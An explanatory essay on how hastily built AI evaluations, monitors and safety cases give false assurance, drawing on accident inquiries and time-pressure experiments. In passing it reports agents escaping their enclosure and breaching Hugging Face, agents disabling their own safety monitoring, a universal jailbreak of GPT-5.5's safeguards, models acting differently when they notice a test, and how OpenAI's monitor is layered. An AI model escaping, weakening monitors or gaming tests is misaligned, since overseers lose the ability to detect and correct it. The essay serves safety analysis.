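# False assurance from hastily built AI evaluations, monitors and safety cases

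## Evaluations, monitors, safety cases and the meaning of false assurance

False assurance is more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence supports. Safety researchers have studied it in aircraft, oil rigs and public works. It matters for artificial intelligence because a handful of companies now build models that can write software, attack computer networks and work for long stretches unattended, and these companies rely largely on their own checks to decide when a model is safe enough to use or sell. They test models before a decision, monitor them with automated systems while they work, and write arguments that the models are safe enough with these safeguards in place. They do much of this work against a deadline. A check built in a hurry can find no danger simply because it could not have detected any.

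### Evaluations

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, used to inform a decision about the model. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could attack a simulated corporate network. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the model could complete the 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

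That result mattered for the decision to release GPT-5.5. Anthropic, a rival developer, had kept Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the public. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 anyway, relying on safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. AISI tested those safeguards too and, in six hours of expert work, found a "universal jailbreak", a general way past them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, so outsiders had to rely on the company's claim.

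Here the evaluation found a dangerous ability. In the opposite, reassuring case, the model fails the task and the developer concludes that it lacks the ability. This conclusion, called a rule-out, supports releasing a model with lighter safeguards. Its reliability depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails when given one plain instruction may succeed on the twentieth attempt, or with a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps). An evaluation is under-elicited if the testers did too little elicitation and so measured less than the model could do.

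OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that every test of what a model *tends* to do is a proxy, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, and that a model may notice the test and behave differently. In one OpenAI study, models given to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one would expect a model to behave better when it notices a test. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the test had some value for ranking models. A release decision needs more than a ranking, because it also depends on how often the model will misbehave.

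### Monitors

A monitor is a system, often itself an AI model, that reads a model's actions or reasoning and flags harmful behaviour. OpenAI published an account of its own monitor in October 2026, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the steps. Classifiers that need little compute first scan the model's internal activity, and OpenAI tunes them to flag too much rather than too little. A second AI model then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. The system may then alert a person.

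The recall of a monitor or test is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags. When a monitor flags nothing, operators conclude that the model did nothing that needed stopping, and they let it keep working with the access it has. That conclusion is justified only if recall is high, and recall depends partly on the model being monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning, which a monitor catches more easily than a model that leaves the intention out.

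### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and other dangerous industries adopted it later. For AI, researchers at AISI have drafted a "cyber inability" argument, which contains the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with supporting evidence. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. For example, "the testers gave the model no tools" would be a defeater for the inference from "the model failed" to "the model lacks the ability".

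If a safety case survives such doubts, the developer treats it as showing that the system may move on to the use in question. By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring one safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before it reached customers. Outsiders mostly see the results in two kinds of document. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report the model's tests and the release decision. A risk report is an argument about how large a model's risks are and what limits them.

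Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise how AI researchers have borrowed the method. They say the claim about cyberattacks comes with evidence but no argument for why that evidence supports it. Their larger objection is that AI safety cases mostly start once the model exists and rest on the developer having looked for problems and found none, whereas an engineer's safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. They grant that the AI work is rigorous in its testing and does not aim at box-ticking, but they think it could become what their field calls "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

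Their complaint can go a little further. A safety case that rests mainly on nobody having found a problem has every weakness of the tests behind it. Good structure and careful wording cannot make up for a test that would have missed the problem.

### Probative blindness

"Probative" means capable of proving something. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". Drawing on four investigated failures, including the Deepwater Horizon blowout, they set three conditions. Someone must have carried out a specific activity at a particular time, someone must have intended or believed that it would give new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs about safety must not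 have changed as a result.

The first condition applies blindness to a particular use of a technique rather than to the technique itself, because the same set of tests can reveal a great deal about one model and nearly nothing about its successor. The second excludes work that was never meant to inform anyone, such as a safety poster. The third concerns the beliefs of the people who decide. A tester's private doubts do not prevent false assurance if they are left out of the summary that reaches the executive who approves the release.

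Taken literally, the third condition is too broad, because a thorough test of a harmless system also leaves everybody believing what they believed before, and nobody would call that test blind. Rae and Alexander have a better formulation, in which an activity is blind if it is *unable* to change belief in either direction. On that reading, a check is blind if no result it might realistically have produced would have changed the decision. They deliberately leave out whether the belief was true, since people can usually judge that only in hindsight. A check that could not have changed the decision is therefore blind even if the model turns out to be harmless, in which case the developer was lucky.

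Two other failures can look like false assurance after an accident. In the first, nobody did the check. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their enclosure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports, from the company's own account, that OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors in the evaluations where the incident began, so they gave no reading, false or otherwise. In the second, the check works and people understand the warning, but no effective response follows. Rae and Alexander call this "neither blind nor safe", because awareness increased but the ability or the will to act was missing.

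These failures need different remedies. An organisation can add a missing check once someone notices its absence, and an ignored warning needs someone with the authority to stop the work. Blindness is harder to fix because the organisation has already spent the effort and considers the question closed. A developer can also acknowledge a gap by saying openly that it has not answered a safety question. Whether a weak check is worse than an acknowledged gap depends on how much the check catches and how far people relax because of it.

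The categories overlap in practice. An organisation that pays little attention to safety may skip some checks and understaff and underfund others, which are then liable to miss the problems they are meant to detect.

### Why a failed check looks like a pass

If a monitor reads a month of an agent's work and raises no alarm, the agent may have done nothing harmful, or it may have done something harmful twice and the monitor missed it both times. Capability tests have the same problem. A model that cannot break into a server scores zero, but so does a model that can, if a bug in the test software crashes its tools.

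False alarms, by contrast, create work for somebody, who gets tired of dealing with them and asks for a repair. A miss creates no work for anyone. We would therefore expect faults that cause false alarms to be fixed fairly soon, while faults that cause misses can remain for years.

Rae and Alexander observe that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. Further clean results cannot confirm this assumption, because a test that cannot detect danger would produce them too. To find out whether a check can reveal danger, somebody has to try it on a danger that is known to be present.

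OpenAI did this with its monitors after the Hugging Face breach, replaying the recorded activity of the escaped agents with its new system switched on. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is much better evidence than a log with no alerts, but it covers only one incident, the one that prompted OpenAI to expand the system. Diario TI also notes that the company ran the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. A live case from September is stronger evidence because nobody staged it. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured address system, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person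 began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks, audits of ordinary traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard.

OpenAI also uses a less resource-intensive method to find unknown misses. According to NDTV Profit, it sends a random 5% of the activity that the first classifiers pass as harmless to the next stage for review. This sample can reveal harms that the classifiers miss, but only if the next reviewer can recognise them.

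A monitor that passed such a trial may also no longer be running. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had weakened its monitoring during software work.

The equivalent trial for a capability evaluation is to run it on a model known to have the ability and see whether the model passes. Safety cases are harder to test this way, and perhaps the nearest equivalent is to plant a flaw in the argument and see whether the reviewers find it.

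### Where haste comes in

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to blindness, among them a strong prior belief that the system is safe and a habit of counting "no problems found" as success. They are right to offer these as tentative hypotheses, because they picked well-documented disasters and did not compare them with projects that went well.

On their account, a shortage of time has two effects. People with less time concentrate on finishing the task and skip details. And if there is no time or money to fix whatever a check might find, people can work diligently and still direct their effort towards supporting what everyone already believes. If that is right, an extra week of testing will do little good while the release date stays fixed.

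How bad the haste may get is a matter of forecast. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, sorts the possibilities into regimes. He works at Redwood Research on measures that would hold even against a model that tries to subvert them. In his "safety case" regime a developer has the time and the will to keep risk very low, which he puts as a chance below 1% that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and below 5% if the model tries hard to get round the safety measures. He thinks it likely that competition will keep developers from holding to this standard. In the "rushed reasonable developer" regime the company takes the danger seriously but is in such a hurry that it cannot carry out its measures carefully or err on the side of caution. The "rushed unreasonable developer" is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. (He adds a fourth regime,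 for a developer caught up in an existential war.)

He imagines that the unreasonable developer has about ten worried employees, who can use perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. Whatever they install must use few resources and stay out of their colleagues' way, or the company will remove it. Some readers replied that even this was too hopeful, and one said that almost every useful measure disturbs other people's work. If so, the checks that survive in such a company will be those that interrupt nobody, and this selection favours checks that detect nothing.

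False assurance is probably hardest to spot at a rushed but reasonable developer. Its staff want a true answer and produce the same kinds of document as a developer with more time, but they have skipped slow work such as better elicitation or a trial on known dangers. A reader of the finished document may not be able to tell that this work is missing.

The top AI model now changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, that the top model on Epoch's index of capabilities has changed 17 times since February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, compared with roughly a year for GPT-4.

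In the summer of 2026, some outside testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they too were getting far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a cap on its use, so a large test may not fit into the days they have. These complaints come from a few people, most of them unnamed, and there is evidence on the other side. OpenAI stated in November 2026 that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and that it had paused internal training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own standards.

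## Safety checks that passed before accidents: Nimrod, Deepwater Horizon and the Boeing 787 battery

Investigators can establish how a safety check failed more easily in older industries than in AI, because after an accident they can read the paperwork, question the people who signed it and take the equipment apart. The three accidents in this section each involved a different kind of check. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested their well about two hours before the rig exploded in 2010. The maker of the Boeing 787's batteries scanned every one for defects, much as an AI developer's monitor scans a model's activity for harm. Each check supported a decision to carry on, although the danger was already present.

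### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, entered RAF service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, within 90 seconds of finishing an air-to-air refuelling over Helmand province, its crew received a fire warning. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) reports that, because of poor design and later modifications, fuel could have reached pipes at 400 degrees at any time since the 1960s.

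Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led a two-year inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod for the British government and published the findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Several chapters concern the safety case, which was prepared between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

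When BAE Systems handed over its work on the safety case in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, and the hot duct, hazard H73, was in both. The people writing the safety case had listed the hazard that later destroyed the aircraft but had not properly assessed it.

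An unfinished hazard list can still protect people if the next reader knows it is unfinished. If BAE Systems had said on the first page that 40% of the hazards remained open, H73 would have been an acknowledged gap, and somebody might have asked about it. The Review found that the company instead gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and when it later dealt with the outstanding hazards, it rated H73 "Tolerable".

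Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, who knew most about how the aircraft flew and leaked, had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

The Review's explanation is that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On that assumption, the safety case was only paperwork. Rae and Alexander note that people had described its purpose beforehand as giving structured evidence for the "high level of corporate confidence" in the aircraft. Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but the aircraft and its use had changed during that time. BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in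 about 1989, the airframes were ageing, and the RAF was using them more heavily from the late 1990s. There had also been fuel leaks since the 1970s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the Review says should have been a "wake up call".

The Review says that BAE Systems rushed the work and cut corners. The Review's summary names no deadline, though, and the job took about four years, so a short schedule was not obviously the problem. The pressure that the Review describes in most detail came from budgets. The ministry's logistics organisation had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years, and the resulting reorganisations distracted people from airworthiness. BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave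 Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but he wanted shorter ones, written with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", and accepted advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at York, that the document should argue that the risks are controlled and say where they are not. Rae and Alexander think the proposal overlooks the confusion that renaming an established practice would cause, but they agree with its premise that people who set out to demonstrate safety look for different things from people who set out to find danger.

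More auditing would not necessarily have helped. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Such an auditor could have confirmed that the Nimrod had a hazard list, that meetings had been held and that the signatures were there. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, the current British manual for military air safety cases, uses the Nimrod safety case as its example of the common pitfalls.

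### Deepwater Horizon's pressure tests

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was preparing to close off the Macondo exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP owned the well, and Transocean operated the rig. Pressure generally rises with the depth of a well, as the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling explains, and at Macondo a cement barrier had to keep high-pressure oil and gas out of the well. The barrier failed, and the resulting blowout killed 11 people, sank the rig and caused one of the largest oil spills in history.

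The crew had tested the cement that day with a "negative pressure test". The weight of the drilling mud in a well helps hold the oil and gas down, which can hide a leak in the cement, so the test removes some of that weight. As gCaptain's *How AUVs Are Used To Spot Oil Plumes After A Spill* describes, the crew replaces the column of mud with much lighter seawater. They then bleed the pressure in the drill pipe to zero and wait. To pass, the well must show no flow and no rise in pressure, since either would mean that fluid was getting in past the cement.

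The negative pressure test was a sensible check, and it gave the right result. The crew could not bring the pressure down to zero on the first attempt but did on the second and third, and each time it rose again. *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (emptywheel, 2010) quotes an early account of BP's investigation, which adds that the system gained 15 barrels of liquid when the crew expected 5.

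The crew attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect". They thought fluid in the riser, the wide pipe around the drill pipe between the rig and the seabed, was squeezing the drill pipe and raising the pressure inside it. If so, the reading would not be evidence about the cement. Rae and Alexander say the effect was previously unknown and that the team invented it to explain the results.

The crew then moved the test to the kill line, one of several narrower pipes that lead into the well, as the latest drilling permit specified. This procedure makes sense only if the kill line and the drill pipe start at the same pressure, and they did not. The kill line stayed at zero while the drill pipe stood at 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew took the zero reading as a pass and disregarded the pressure on the drill pipe.

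Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* reports that the National Commission suggested spacer, a fluid pumped between the mud and the seawater, may have clogged the kill line. A blocked line shows no flow even if the well is leaking. If so, the crew replaced a test that had detected the leak with one that could not detect it. James Dupree, a BP senior vice president, later told congressional staff that an earlier test result was "not satisfactory" and "inconclusive", according to emptywheel's *A More Revealing BP Hearing* (2010). He also considered the later test unsatisfactory, which showed 1,400 pounds of pressure on the drill pipe and zero on the kill line.

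The misreading mattered so much because nothing else checked the barrier once the cement was in place. A team on the rig could have run a cement bond log, a survey of the cement from inside the well, but it flew back to shore after a decision to rely on the pressure tests. The Commission thought such logs were of limited use in a well like Macondo, but said BP should have run one anyway. The blowout preventer, the large valve assembly meant to seal the well in an emergency, also failed. Analysts had written a 472-page risk assessment of its control system alone, but they did not consider that the drill pipe might buckle and become hard to cut, which is how the device failed.

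Rae and Alexander emphasize that the crew believed the pressure tests were a routine check and expected them to pass. They do not point to a deadline for the tests, so haste can at most be inferred from their account. The schedule's effect is clearer in an earlier check, the last stability test of the cement mixture, which laboratory staff finished only after the crew had pumped the cement into the well.

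### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing; nobody died in either incident. In both aircraft one cell of a lithium-ion battery had short-circuited, overheated and set off the cells next to it, a process called thermal runaway. GS Yuasa made the batteries, Thales designed the subsystem around them, Boeing was responsible for the whole electrical system, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw certification.

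GS Yuasa inspected each finished battery by eye and with a CT scanner, looking for stray debris and for wrinkles in the cell windings. It rejected fewer than 1% of them. American investigators attributed the low rejection rate to the scanners' resolution, which was set too coarse to show debris or wrinkles, rather than to good manufacturing. They found numerous defects when they took apart batteries that had flown. Scanning a battery with a known wrinkle would have quickly exposed the problem, but Rae and Alexander mention no such trial.

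The battery's design depended on another check, from November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit, saw that the damage did not spread, and concluded that a short in one cell would neither spread to other cells nor start a fire. It documented only one such test. The test used a development battery rather than the final design, at a temperature below the battery's maximum of 158°F (70°C), and the set-up did not fully represent the installation in the aircraft. Any of these differences could have made the installed battery behave worse than the one tested.

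Thales then used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and FAA engineers reviewed the result. According to Rae and Alexander, the finished assessment put the rate of cells venting smoke at less than one per ten billion flight hours. Both incidents happened within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours, a rate of one per 26,000 hours. An estimate a thousand times more cautious would still have been too low by a factor of nearly 400.

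GS Yuasa had over 14,000 lithium cells of similar design in service with no thermal runaway, but that record could support only a modest claim about safety. If something runs for N hours without a failure, a common statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 3/N per hour, with 95% confidence. To support a rate of one in ten billion per hour, the cells would have needed 30 billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take 14,000 cells more than two centuries of continuous use.

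Several groups of engineers at Boeing and the FAA reviewed the safety assessment, and none noticed that it assumed, without adequate support, that a failure would stay in one cell. Each reviewer knew that others had already judged the battery safe, and none repeated the nail test. So although the reviews were formally independent, the later approvals increased confidence without providing much new evidence.

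I know of no ground in Rae and Alexander's account for blaming a deadline here.

Boeing was competing hard with Airbus, but more than six years passed between the nail test and the fires, which was plenty of time to repeat the test.

### Four kinds of failure

Rae and Alexander studied the 787 and Deepwater Horizon alongside the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the Australian government's Home Insulation Program of 2009, a stimulus scheme in which four installers died. From these cases they derived four ways in which a check can leave people's beliefs unchanged.

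Sometimes the analysts miss the hazard or misjudge its size. The nail test and the assessment of the Nimrod's hazard H73 are both examples, although Rae and Alexander mention the Nimrod only in passing.

In other cases, the check detects the problem but people blame the check. Rae and Alexander call one version of this "double dipping": repeating a test until it passes. The Deepwater Horizon crew did this with the pressure tests. The cement mixture was also unstable in three laboratory tests, and each time people blamed the test conditions.

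Repeating a test until it passes raises the chance of a false pass. If a leaking well has a 10% chance of passing any single test by luck, a crew that tests up to four times and stops at the first pass will approve about one leaking well in three, assuming the results are independent (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Changing the test between attempts can be worse, because one of the new versions may pass even a leaking well. Repeating a test is reasonable when there is independent evidence that something went wrong with it, but there was no such evidence for the "bladder effect" explanation.

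A third failure is motivated scepticism, in which people examine bad news more strictly than good news. After foam insulation repeatedly broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, NASA managers required engineers to prove that a foam strike was dangerous, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

Finally, analysts may be rightly uncertain but fail to convey this to decision-makers. The clearest example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry after a piece of foam struck its left wing during launch. During the flight, a team of engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which predicted dangerous damage. The team believed that Crater tended to exaggerate and judged the damage acceptable, but they were not confident and asked for images of the wing from outside sources. Nobody passed the request on. By the time the analysis reached the mission's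 managers, it left out most of the team's uncertainty, and the managers took it as confirmation that the strike was harmless.

### Seven conditions, and what a deadline does to them

The table lists all seven of the conditions that Rae and Alexander think lead to such failures, with examples from their four cases.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| People already believe that the system is safe | On the day of the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon held a ceremony for seven years without a lost-time incident |
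| Attention moves from safety to compliance | A generic decision tree determined that the cement-logging team could go home |
| Success means finding no problems | NASA slides gave a 99% chance of no foam loss, using a selective sample of flights; investigators later put the chance of a loss at 10% |
| People want certainty and closure | Officials told the Australian minister that a "comprehensive risk assessment" was in hand |
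| Staff lack the skills or resources for the check | The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before |
| Safety work is separate from design and operations | No electrician attended the industry meeting on home insulation |
| Problems are hard to act on once found | Questioning the 787 battery analysis would have meant reopening a plan that the FAA had approved |

Rae and Alexander connect time pressure mainly with the last condition, and their best evidence is the insulation scheme. Officials and consultants treated its start date of 1 July 2009 as fixed. In February, industry representatives had told them about installers' deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation, which conducts electricity. Risk workshops followed in March, and the officials finalised a risk register on 9 April. The register left out training, competence and workplace safety, although people had raised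 all three earlier. One industry representative said he had been told not to "rock the boat". Two of the four men who died under the scheme were electrocuted when metal staples went through foil. The safety work left the officials less aware of the danger than they had been at the start.

A deadline probably worsens at least two of the other conditions. It makes people less able to do a check well, because they choose the tool that gives an answer soonest. The shuttle engineers used Crater, which produced results quickly, on a strike far outside the range for which anyone had validated it. A deadline also strengthens the wish for closure, since an inconclusive result delays the project almost as much as a bad one. The Nimrod's safety case took four years, which suggests that strong prior belief and a habit of compliance can arise without a deadline.

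### The limits of learning from accidents

All of this evidence is retrospective. Rae and Alexander selected major accidents whose official accounts already treated mistaken beliefs about safety as important, so they were bound to find such beliefs. They also took the investigators' causal claims at face value. The evidence also leaves out any accidents that checks prevented, because no commission would have investigated a crew that repeated a pressure test, accepted the bad result and repaired the cement.

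The lack of any comparison with checks that worked matters most for the seven conditions. Rae and Alexander say these conditions prevail in many, perhaps most, organisations that work with safety-critical systems. If so, a researcher would probably have found them in four uneventful projects as well, so finding them before four accidents tells us little about whether they caused the failures. The descriptions of the four kinds of failure are better supported. The scanner's settings and the 1,400 pounds of pressure are documented, and they show how those particular checks failed, whatever the cause.

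Rae and Alexander's method also assumes that people acted reasonably on what they believed, because an observer cannot tell from actions alone whether somebody was mistaken or negligent. This is a fair way to avoid blaming people in hindsight, but it would miss the deliberate concealment that the Review found in the Nimrod case. Better analysis would not have been enough there, because the project team also needed to see the list of open hazards.

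Rae and Alexander suggest studying ordinary safety work and counting how often a check significantly changes a design or an operation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write that there is little empirical evidence of what benefits safety cases deliver, even as more industries adopt them.

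## Experiments on testing under time pressure

Accident reports rarely show whether haste made a check worse, because nobody can rerun a check such as the Deepwater Horizon's pressure tests with more time. Experimenters can study the effect of haste on less dangerous work by giving two groups the same task, putting one under time pressure and comparing the results. Most of the experiments on testing use students to test ordinary software.

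Under time pressure, people might run fewer tests, design worse tests that would miss the problem however many they ran, or read the results of good tests less critically, for example by explaining away a bad result. Outsiders can notice a shortage of tests most easily, since a report can state how many the team ran. Badly chosen tests and dismissed results are much harder to detect from a report, so they are more likely to cause false assurance.

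### Faster work and fewer defects found

Researchers distinguish efficiency, the number of defects people find per hour, from effectiveness, the total number they find. Time pressure usually raises efficiency. Whether it lowers effectiveness depends on how much time people lose and how much faster they work.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review by Kuutila and colleagues, includes an experiment on manual software testing by Mäntylä and Itkonen. Testers under time pressure were more efficient but less effective (p < 0.001 for both). *Time Pressure*, by Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), reports that the gain in efficiency was 71%. A tester who finds defects 71% faster but has only half the time would still find fewer overall, about 86% as many.

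Mäntylä's team acknowledged that the two groups in the earlier experiment had not worked under equal conditions, and ran a more careful experiment. They asked 54 students at Aalto University in Finland to read the requirements for a cash machine or an online shop, write test cases from them and record any defects in the requirements. Most students did this twice, once under time pressure and once without it. To create time pressure, the researchers multiplied each student's score by a number that shrank with every minute spent, from 1.8 at five minutes to 1 at 45 minutes and 0.2 at 85 minutes.

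Efficiency rose by 1.28 standard deviations in writing test cases, a large effect, and by 0.65 in finding defects. Effectiveness did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods can help with well-structured, straightforward tasks.

Under this scheme, the students could continue when they thought the work needed it and accept a lower multiplier. Testers with a fixed release date don't have that option, so the result probably understates what they lose when time runs out.

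Other experiments in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* suggest that the effect depends on the task. In short maintenance jobs, pressure made no difference when the program had documentation, but cut the time spent by 20% when it had none. In an experiment by Fehrenbacher and Smith on choosing software to buy, people under pressure concentrated on higher-level topics, while people without it put more effort into details. Participants who were short of time and had to justify their choice in writing searched for information best. This is one result from one kind of task, but it suggests that a rushed team should keep its written justifications even if it has to drop something else.

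McDaniel gave 179 professional staff auditors an accounting task and found that, as in manual testing, time pressure made them more efficient but less effective. There is also some evidence from industry. When Firefox moved to rapid releases, the project had to hire extra testers and still reduced the coverage of its regression tests, which check that new code has not broken old functions. Of the three possible harms, the best supported is that people with too little time often check less, even though they work faster.

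### Tests that can only confirm

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and neglect evidence that could refute it. Software testers show it when they mostly check that a program meets its specification. Suppose the specification for a phone number field states only that it accepts digits. A tester looking for confirmation would enter digits, while one looking for problems might also enter a plus sign, as people do for international calls, because the specification doesn't cover that case. Causevic and colleagues found in an industrial experiment that tests outside the specification were more likely to detect defects. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of research on the subject, links confirmation bias in testing to more defects in finished products.

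*The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* (Salman, 2019), a doctoral thesis, includes the most direct test of whether haste strengthens confirmation bias. At the University of Oulu in Finland, Salman and two colleagues asked master's students to design tests for MusicFone, an application that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. The students worked from a requirements document and a screenshot, and did not run the tests. More than 80% of them had under six months' testing experience. In earlier lectures, their teachers had specifically encouraged them to think of disconfirming tests.

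Five people in a pilot had needed 45 minutes on average, so the researchers gave one group 30 minutes and the other 60. They reminded the 30-minute group three times how long it had left. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median time pressure the students felt was 83 in the 30-minute group and 55 in the other.

The researchers then compared how much of each kind of testing a student had covered. They counted 18 possible confirming tests and 50 possible disconfirming ones, and gave each student a score:

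z = c/18 − i/50

Here c is the number of confirming tests the student wrote and i the number of disconfirming ones. A student who wrote nine confirming tests and five disconfirming ones would score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and any score above zero counts as bias. All 42 students in the analysis scored above zero. Such a score is fairly easy to get, because a student who wrote five tests of each kind would also score above zero. Still, a plain count also showed bias, as both groups wrote significantly more confirming tests than disconfirming ones, with a large effect in each.

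Time pressure did not significantly change the bias. Students given half an hour wrote 174 valid tests and those given an hour wrote 197, so halving the time reduced the number of tests by only about 12%. Of the 23 additional tests from the one-hour group, 21 were confirming. This group also had a slightly higher average bias score, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Six of its 21 members stopped before the hour was up.

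The students used the extra half hour to write more tests of the kind they were already writing. This is evidence against the idea that a longer schedule alone makes a check more probing. It also fits the Nimrod safety case, where time was not obviously short.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of haste. With 21 people in each group, it had only about an even chance, by a standard calculation, of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). Salman and other colleagues therefore repeated it three times, twice at outside institutions, and pooled the results with the original. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) reports that time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias across the four experiments combined.

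The pooled result deserves more weight than the original experiment because it draws on more people and more places. It is still not very secure, because results differed between sites and Salman and colleagues could not trace the differences to any site feature they examined. Interviews with 12 practitioners for Salman's thesis agree with the pooled result, as time pressure emerged from them as a major cause of confirming tests. But practitioners can be wrong about why they test as they do, and the interviews and all four experiments come from overlapping teams.

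Haste therefore probably makes people design somewhat worse tests. Confirmation bias is better established than the effect of haste on it, and it appears even in people with plenty of time. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* offers preliminary evidence that ChatGPT also shows this bias when designing tests.

### Reading the results in a hurry

The Oulu students never saw a test fail, so their experiment could not show how people under pressure interpret bad news. Evidence on that comes mostly from criminal justice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of confirmation bias among pathologists working with AI advice, summarises two of the main experiments. Ask and Granhag had criminal investigators judge witness statements that either supported or contradicted the main theory of a case. They found that investigators under time pressure relied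 more on their existing beliefs and less on outside information, and responded less to later evidence. Hernandez and Preston found that a timer had a similar effect on legal judgements.

The investigators' task resembles a safety review in that a reviewer who already believes a system is safe must also decide how much weight to give a contrary result. But witness statements are more open to interpretation than many test results. A program crash, for example, is hard to explain away, although someone can always blame the test set-up.

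Some findings go in the opposite direction. In one experiment in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, people under high time pressure were less willing to continue with a troubled software project. An accounting study that Mäntylä and colleagues cite found that pressure reduced the harm done by irrelevant information, presumably because people had less time to be distracted by it. Reading less can therefore improve a judgement if what people skip is irrelevant, but a safety team in a hurry will not always know in advance which results are irrelevant.

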